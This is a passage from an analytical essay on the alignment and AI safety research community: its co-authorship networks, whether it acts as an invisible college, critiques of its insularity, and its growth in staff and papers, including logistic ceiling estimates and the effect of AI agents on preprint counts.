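Within this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. For safety authors alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics authors 68.2%. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but a collaboration across the divide counts against each side separately and only once in the total. For every such collaboration, there were

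0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics.

The share on the same side is then (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), which rounds to the published 83.1%.

This calculation allows only two groups, but 51% of the authors in the network had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these authors out or assigned each to one side. If they left the mixed authors out, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields. It would then be wrong to conclude, as they do, that over four in five of all collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

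The divide is still real. If the same authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about 51% of these collaborations would have been within one side. Roytburg and Miller also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were linked by at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

#### The few who bridge the two fields

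They then counted how many of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields ran through the authors with the most co-authors. They compared the result with two randomized versions of the network. In the first, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the second, they rewired the network at random but kept each author's number of co-authors the same.

| Share of shortest chains through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Network rewired |
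|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table gives results for authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that a handful of brokers hold safety and ethics together. But shuffling the labels hardly changes the figures, so most of this concentration is not due to the boundary between the two fields and would appear between almost any two groups in the same network.

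The actual network also does not fall apart faster than the random ones, contrary to their claim. After 200 authors are removed, the top 5% lose about 37 percentage points in the actual network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 in the rewired network.

The rewired network is the better comparison for detecting a core. The top 1%, about 46 people, carry considerably more of the chains than their numbers of co-authors alone would produce. This is moderate evidence that AI research on safety and ethics has a central group, but not that alignment research has one, because the study measured chains between the two fields and not within safety. The study also left out preprints, forums and the 78% of authors with only one paper, who include the transient authors.

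As in Price and Beaver's study, co-authorship also cannot show whether the heads of different laboratories talk to one another.

### Membership and the choice of problems

An invisible college has no formal membership. The Alignment Forum is better described as a selective society within the alignment community, because it has a list of members and people who decide whom to add. The wider community comes closer to meeting this criterion, since people can write alignment papers without joining anything.

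But most people who do this work full time first need an employer, funder or mentor to select them. These formal structures are growing. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data study posted on LessWrong, describes a field that once had a single main donor. Around 2023, government funding overtook philanthropy, with half a dozen national bodies involved. More organizations started in 2024 than in any earlier year.

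There is some direct evidence for the last condition, that members choose problems together. The forum asked 34 early users to rate what they wanted to read on a scale from 1 to 5. Informal discussion of research methods and of why people pursued one agenda over another scored 4.1, almost as high as new research. Researchers have also set problems for one another. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32.

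Prizes and announcements show that researchers influence one another's choice of problem, but they don't show that a group divides the work among its members. The DeepMind team also made its own decision about sparse autoencoders, even though it told everyone else. Some insiders complain of too little coordination. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of current research posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the field has "no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why". If an invisible college were coordinating the whole area, its members should at least know which problems the others had abandoned, though they may know this without having told the index's compilers.

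Funders could be choosing the problems instead. *A genealogy of AI safety* partly tests this by comparing grants with scientific attention. Interpretability received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, which suggests that grants did not steer researchers towards it. However, companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for interpretability research from their own budgets, so employers could still have steered researchers towards it.

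### One college or several

Early informal exchange, signs of a core and discussion of which problems to work on all suggest that the alignment community is an invisible college. Its concentration in a few cities and firms is a reason to doubt this. If most private exchange is between people with the same employer, the community may instead be several company research departments that read one another's posts. The openness of its forum is a weaker objection, since a group can talk in public and still rely on private drafts.

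The growth of employers, government institutes and training programmes also fits the last of Mullins's four stages, in which training becomes routine. The case for an invisible college was probably stronger around 2018 to 2021, when the field was smaller and had fewer sources of money. Today the community as a whole looks more like Crane's social circle, with no clear boundary and most members linked indirectly. It may contain one or more invisible colleges, perhaps around particular problems, but there isn't enough public evidence to identify them.

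### Criticism of the community's norms

Critics have been more interested in what alignment researchers come to agree on than in how they communicate. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call the people around AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its forecasting, research, prize competitions and online community-building. In their view, building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, so outsiders need to understand its culture before they can evaluate its claims.

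They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job at an AI company and later notices how much the community has shaped her decisions. If many recruits arrive this way, they risk agreeing quickly and staying wrong, as in Paul David's model. But the example doesn't show how many researchers took that path or how many changed their minds along the way.

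In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) draw on Ahmed and colleagues to describe the community as a dynamic but insular group that has its own terms and sources and developed mostly outside universities. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from their definitions, because they assigned each paper to a single category and counted papers mainly about discrimination as ethics.

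Other critics argue that the community defines its subject too narrowly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, a familiar engineering problem. They warn that tying safety to human extinction may exclude researchers who approach it differently. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many safety researchers would probably agree that their field includes any project meant to reduce harm from AI, but that they often speak and act as if it were narrower.

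These reviews show that much safety research happens outside the community. They are weaker evidence that the community excludes the researchers who do it, since many of them may never have wanted to join.

#### Who checks the results

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) raises the more specific concern that alignment researchers rarely have their results independently checked. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten papers for five practices.

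| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 |
| Cites an independent check of its central claim | 0 of 10 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from 0 to 27.8%. The upper end is more than one paper in four, though Navaie concludes that independent checks cannot be common. He coded all the papers himself and calls the results indicative. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is in progress.

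A more basic problem with the measure is that a paper reporting a new result can hardly cite a replication of it, because replications normally come afterwards. Finding out whether anyone checked the result would require looking at later papers and at the comments on the forum. Navaie also coded no papers from other parts of AI for comparison, and he notes that independent replication is uncommon there too. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether alignment researchers are unusually lax.

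Still, informal checking inside a group does not solve the problem he describes. If five friends find an error in a draft, the published result improves, but a regulator or a researcher elsewhere cannot tell whether anyone checked it.

#### Replies from within

The people who run the Alignment Forum argue that it is a better place for discussion than a journal because posts are published immediately, many readers judge each one, and newcomers can find everything in one place. This answers the charge that the community hides its work, but not the charge that readers reward views they already hold, a tendency that karma-weighted votes could strengthen.

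When someone posted the abstract and introduction of Ahmed and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, the post drew only three comments. One reader complained that the introduction was hard to read and its main point unclear, and the poster replied that the paper was not theirs. Three comments are too few to represent the community, but none of them rebutted the paper.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's faults by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* argues that the charge of insularity is overstated, because the community includes law professors as well as computer scientists, and philosophers, journalists and biologists have raised similar concerns. Having people from different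 professions gives some protection against narrow thinking, but less if they all learned about AI risk from the same few sources.

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer asked safety researchers about the community's biggest mistakes. He also asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others, a sensible precaution in a group where a few people have a lot of influence.

### The survey that would decide it

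Nobody appears to have published a survey of alignment researchers like Crane's. The closest is a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, reported in *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post. About half of the respondents regarded the Alignment Forum as their main platform for sharing research, but the question was about websites, whereas Crane asked about people.

A better survey would start with two lists of researchers. The narrow one would cover people who had published on alignment in the previous three years, on a forum or elsewhere, and the broad one would add authors of other safety papers. Both should include people who have since left. Each person would answer four questions:

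1. Who read your last substantial piece of work before it became public, and when?
2. Whose advice led you to take up or drop a problem?
3. Who taught you a technique that you could not have learned from written sources?
4. Where did you and each person you named work at the time?

The investigators would also need to decide in advance what would count for and against an invisible college.

| Question | Result that favours an invisible college | Result that counts against it |
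|---|---|---|
| Who sees drafts early? | The same readers, across several employers | Mostly colleagues at the same employer |
| Does a core link the rest? | Removing a few people breaks up the network more than in shuffled versions | Removing them makes no more difference than chance |
| Who influences the choice of problems? | Researchers at other organizations | Managers, funders or published papers |

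Location needs a similar comparison. Suppose half the researchers live in the Bay Area, a quarter in southern England and a quarter in a third region. If they chose readers without regard to place, 37.5% of choices would stay within a region (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) and 62.5% would cross regions. If 50% of actual choices crossed regions, that would suggest a scattered group with some local preference, while 10% would suggest separate local groups.

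Collins's objection would still apply, since people forget weak ties and may not know where they learned something. Investigators could check some answers against the dates on shared documents and the acknowledgments at the end of posts. Confidentiality would be a harder problem, because many of the people they would most want to ask now work for AI companies and may not be allowed to say who saw a draft or why a team dropped a problem.

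## Where alignment research stands on a growth curve

The available measures of how large alignment research has become, and whether its growth is slowing, are counts of people and counts of papers. A survey of who talks to whom would not show either. The headcounts cover staff at organizations that work on AI safety, while the paper counts cover anyone who publishes on it, including authors who publish once and leave. Both are counts for AI safety, which is broader than alignment because it also includes preventing people from misusing AI systems.

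### Counting people

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, Stephen McAleese listed the organizations he could find and estimated the full-time staff of each, mainly from their websites. In September 2025 he counted about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022.

Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year. McAleese's exponential fit to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. His 2022 model forecast 484 technical staff for 2025, and he counted 604. Faster growth may explain some of the difference, but he had also added organizations missing from his first list.

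A straight line fits the number of non-technical staff well, although growth seems to speed up around 2023. McAleese describes the line as growth of about 30% a year, but the percentage growth rate of a rising straight line falls over time. A field that adds 50 people every year grows by 50% when it has 100 people and by 10% when it has 500.

One reader thought the technical series was starting to look like an S-curve. McAleese replied that the year was not over, so organizations founded in its last months were missing. As a check, the table totals the 2025 staff of the organizations on his list by founding year. The 2024 total excludes 25 people at three organizations that closed that year.

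| Year founded | Staff at new organizations | Total technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 154 | 154 |
| 2021 | 110 | 264 |
| 2022 | 122 | 386 |
| 2023 | 136 | 522 |
| 2024 | 83 | 580 |
| 2025 (to September) | 24 | 604 |

The formula for estimating a ceiling from three equally spaced totals gives 620 people when applied to 2021, 2023 and 2025, so the field would be close to its maximum size. The months missing from the 2025 data do not explain this result. If new organizations kept adding staff at the same pace until December, the total would be 612 and the ceiling about 630.

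The bend probably comes from how McAleese dated the staff. He gave each organization its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding, so all 40 of the safety researchers he counted at Anthropic appear from 2021 onwards. If ten organizations opened every year and each hired one person a year, the true totals over four years would be 10, 30, 60 and 100, which is accelerating growth. Backdating the final headcounts would give 40, 70, 90 and 100, which looks like a field near its ceiling.

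The series therefore cannot show where the field is on a growth curve. Backdating also makes the early counts too high, which makes the fitted growth rate too low. A reader who remembered 2015 told McAleese that his figure of about 50 technical staff for that year was too high, and he agreed.

The latest totals include both undercounts and overcounts. McAleese counted ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a member put the number at about 18. He also counted 25 non-technical staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a researcher thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The Berkeley member said that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organization, and expected the overall count to be too low.

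### Counting papers

Silva and Oduro used one definition of safety for every year from 2020 to 2025, so their counts avoid the backdating problem. They counted a paper if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. The figure for 2021 and 2022 in the table is their total of 2,182 papers minus the counts for the other years.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
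|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

From 2020 to 2025 the number of papers grew by an average of 107% a year, doubling in just under twelve months. McAleese's headcount grew several times more slowly. In 2025 there were more than two safety papers for each of the 604 technical staff in his count. Conference papers usually have several authors, so most of the authors probably work outside the organizations on his list.

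Yearly output was still rising in 2025. If the cumulative total follows a logistic curve, it has not reached its inflection point, so it must level off at more than twice the 2,182 papers already published, or about 4,400. This reasoning doesn't give an upper limit.

If the yearly count follows a logistic curve instead, it will level off. The three-point formula, applied to the counts for 2023 to 2025, puts that level at about 1,880 papers a year. The next table shows how this estimate changes if the 2024 count is lower and the other two stay the same.

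| Safety papers in 2024 | Estimated ceiling (papers a year) | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 580 (as counted) | 1,880 | 1,720 |
| 522 (10% fewer) | 2,650 | 2,070 |
| 464 (20% fewer) | 11,800 | 3,140 |
| 452 (22% fewer) | None | 3,680 |

An error of about a fifth in one year's count is enough to remove the ceiling, while an equal percentage error in every year would change the ceiling by only that percentage. The errors could plausibly be uneven, because a language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and authors may have become more likely to describe similar work as "safety" once the subject was popular.

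The curve's exact fit to 2023, 2024 and 2025 is not evidence for it, because some logistic curve passes through any three points of this kind. Extended backwards, the curve gives two papers for 2020, when there were 34, and 43 for 2021 and 2022 together, when there were 126. The jump from 160 papers to 580 in one year may have been a one-off response to the spread of chatbots, in which case slower growth afterwards would not mean that the field was approaching a limit.

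The forecast also depends on whether the formula is fitted to cumulative or yearly counts. Fitted to the cumulative totals for the same three years, it gives a ceiling of about 6,900 papers in all. The two fits give similar forecasts for 2026, about 1,870 papers from the cumulative fit and 1,720 from the yearly one. For 2027, the cumulative fit forecasts a drop to about 1,560 papers, while the yearly fit forecasts a rise to about 1,850. The data so far don't show whether the field's yearly output is about to level off or shrink.

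#### A topic that did slow down

Alignment research can be compared with research on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked topics in 80,814 papers at five leading conferences. It found about 128 papers on diffusion models in 2022, 757 in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025.

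This topic grew 2.2-fold in 2024, the same as safety did a year later, but by only 24% in 2025. At the end of 2024, the formula would have given a forecast of about 1,970 papers for 2025, within 7% of the actual number. But it would also have given an estimated ceiling of 2,013 papers a year, which the topic passed in 2025.

The formula can therefore usefully forecast the next year when growth is slowing, even if its ceiling is wrong. This is only one topic, though, and Khanbayov and Kurban describe reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards, as growing steadily throughout the period. The 2026 count will be a better guide to safety research than any curve fitted to the earlier years. A count near 1,700 would suggest a slowdown, while one above 3,000 would make a ceiling of 1,880 very unlikely.

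### What else changes the counts

#### The definition of safety

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic counted explainability, fairness, privacy, ethics and policy as part of the field. They searched three databases for papers published from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase from 2015. At least 3,052 of the papers had "machine learning" as a keyword. By their definition, the field had thousands of papers before Silva and Oduro's series began. That series has only 34 papers in its first year.

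Even two studies from the same year can disagree about which papers count as safety research. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose definition of safety includes the robustness and explainability of AI systems in general. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

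Silva and Oduro used one definition throughout, but they took it from recent company frameworks and research agendas. It leaves out work on making narrow image classifiers robust, which older agendas counted as safety. A present-day definition can therefore make the early years look emptier than they seemed at the time, and growth look steeper.

#### The growth of machine learning

The number of papers at the five conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, growing about 30% a year. At that rate, a topic with a constant share of these papers would double its number of papers every 2.7 years without becoming more popular.

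The growth of the conferences themselves accounts for very little of the growth in safety papers so far, but it matters a great deal for forecasts. If safety had kept its 2020 share of the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, it would have had 99 papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. The three-point formula, applied to safety's shares for 2023 to 2025, gives a ceiling of 7.6% of accepted papers. That would have been about 1,540 papers in 2025, and it will be about 4,500 by 2030 if the conferences keep growing at their recent rate of 24% a year. Using the number of safety papers instead of their share gives a fixed ceiling of 1,880 a year.

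#### Work that companies do not publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They found some evidence that these institutions published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. The decline was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have held back papers for competitive reasons.

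Silva and Oduro's count more than tripled over the same period, so secrecy has not stopped the public literature from growing. But if companies publish less of their work, the number of papers could level off while the research continues to expand. Crane's method of inferring an area's stage from its publications assumes that researchers publish roughly the same proportion of their work each year.

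Publication counts also miss work for reasons other than company secrecy. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting safety work never reached peer-reviewed outlets and appeared only as preprints or in blog posts and their comments. Some organizations had chosen not to publish most of their work. Silva and Oduro's count also leaves out preprints, journals and workshops.

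### AI agents and the number of papers

Since late 2025, it has become harder to estimate the number of researchers from the number of papers. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, fitted a growth trend to monthly arXiv submissions and looked for dates when the rate changed. One change came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released AI agents that could work through long tasks by themselves.

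From then until September 2026, submissions outside computer science ran about 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics rose most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. A rise in the number of authors accounted for about two-thirds of that growth. Higher output per author and smaller teams contributed about equally to the rest.

Contaldi found no such jump in the categories where most alignment preprints probably appear. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions in artificial intelligence were about 5% below trend, which could be chance, and those in computational linguistics were 21% below. Submissions still grew by 43% in artificial intelligence and 19% in computational linguistics in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. So the change in arXiv as a whole is not in itself a reason to think that AI agents have inflated the number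 of alignment papers.

However, a total can hide such an effect. In quantitative biology, submissions fell by 3% over the same period, but the number of single-author papers rose by 44%. Contaldi thought the rise in single-author papers across several fields would be expected if agents can now carry a research problem through to the end, but he could not tell whether the agents were doing work that would once have gone to students and postdoctoral researchers. Single-author papers in alignment research could have risen in the same way while other causes slowed the field's growth. Theoretical alignment work would be the first place to look, because it resembles mathematics and needs no experiments.

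This evidence is indirect. Contaldi compared dates and fields and did not try to identify which papers agents had helped to write, so some other change that affected theoretical fields in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern. For his own paper, an agent working under his direction collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote a first draft in less than four hours. He estimated that this would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

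Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two new papers a month. Submissions showed no visible drop in the first three weeks. But if the limit starts to hold back prolific authors, it could flatten the curve of preprints without any change in how much research people do.

#### When output no longer depends on recruitment

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research with little human help. Suppose 600 people each write one paper in the first year, nobody new joins, and such systems double each person's output every year. The field publishes 600 papers in the first year, then 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800. The number of papers grows exponentially even though recruitment has stopped.

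In Crane's account, a literature grows because researchers draw in other researchers. A rise in papers is evidence of this only if output per person stays fairly steady, as Goffman and Warren found in mast cell research. With automated researchers, the cost of computing or the number of people who can check the results may limit how many papers are produced, and neither depends on how many newcomers a field attracts.

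An investigator could separate these effects by splitting growth into more authors, more papers per author and smaller teams, as Contaldi did for mathematics. For alignment, this would require a list of authors for each year, all compiled under one definition. The method would still miss systems that companies use for research they never publish.

### Subareas at different stages

The total combines topics with very different histories. The paper counts in the next table are Silva and Oduro's percentages multiplied by their yearly totals. Agent foundations is the theory of how an idealized agent would reason and make decisions.

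| Group of topics | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 | 417 | 56% | 33% |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations | 6 | about 770 | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 7 or 8 | 18% | 0.6% |

Agent foundations had only 37 papers in the six years. Its share fell almost to zero, but its output hardly changed, so at these conferences it has levelled off rather than declined. The number of people working in the area seems to have fallen. McAleese's list has 18 staff at four organizations before 2024, and eight after the oldest of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, closed its technical programme that year. The numbers are small, and researchers in this area often publish on forums instead of at conferences, so neither measure is enough to tell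 whether the area has reached Crane's last stage.

Interpretability is a clearer case of growth, even though its share of safety papers also fell. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the step-by-step procedures inside a neural network. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on it in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Growth was faster from 2024 to 2025 than in the year before, so the three-point formula gives no ceiling.

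Publication can lag behind researchers' judgment, however. In March 2025, Google DeepMind retreated from sparse autoencoders, one of the main methods in mechanistic interpretability, after disappointing results. Yet the number of papers in the area nearly quadrupled that year. Many of them may describe work begun before those results were known.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base their forecasts partly on four warning signs, such as recent appearance and rapid growth at several conferences. In a test on past data, these signs picked out 71 topics, of which 19 (27%) went on to at least triple in size, twice the rate among all the topics they checked.

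Alignment research can keep growing while each of its topics levels off, if new topics start quickly enough. Its growth might then look exponential for many years, even though every topic followed an S-curve. Crane's stages would apply to individual topics, such as mechanistic interpretability or agent foundations, but not to the whole field.

### Money as a possible ceiling

Money could limit alignment research, as Price expected it to limit science as a whole, well before the field runs out of problems or recruits. If the cost per researcher stays the same, a technical staff that doubles every 3.6 years needs a budget that doubles as often. At an assumed $250,000 per person, 600 people cost $150 million a year, and continued growth of 21% would add about $30 million in the first year.

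No single sponsor pays for all alignment research. On McAleese's list, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta employ 90 of the 604 technical staff, or about 15%. University groups have about 130, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any other organization. More than half of the staff are elsewhere, mostly at non-profits and start-ups. A funding cut by any one sponsor would affect only part of the field, unless many of these smaller organizations depend on the same donors.

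Universities may already be training fewer potential recruits. Contaldi cites a 15% fall in doctoral admissions at major American research universities for autumn 2026, caused mainly by cuts in federal research funding. The figure covers all subjects, so it does not show how many future alignment researchers the field has lost. Any effect on the number of papers would take several years to appear.

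The headcount could level off because of a shortage of money or a shortage of recruits. If money is short, employers and training programmes will turn away more and more qualified applicants, whereas a shortage of recruits will leave them with posts they cannot fill.
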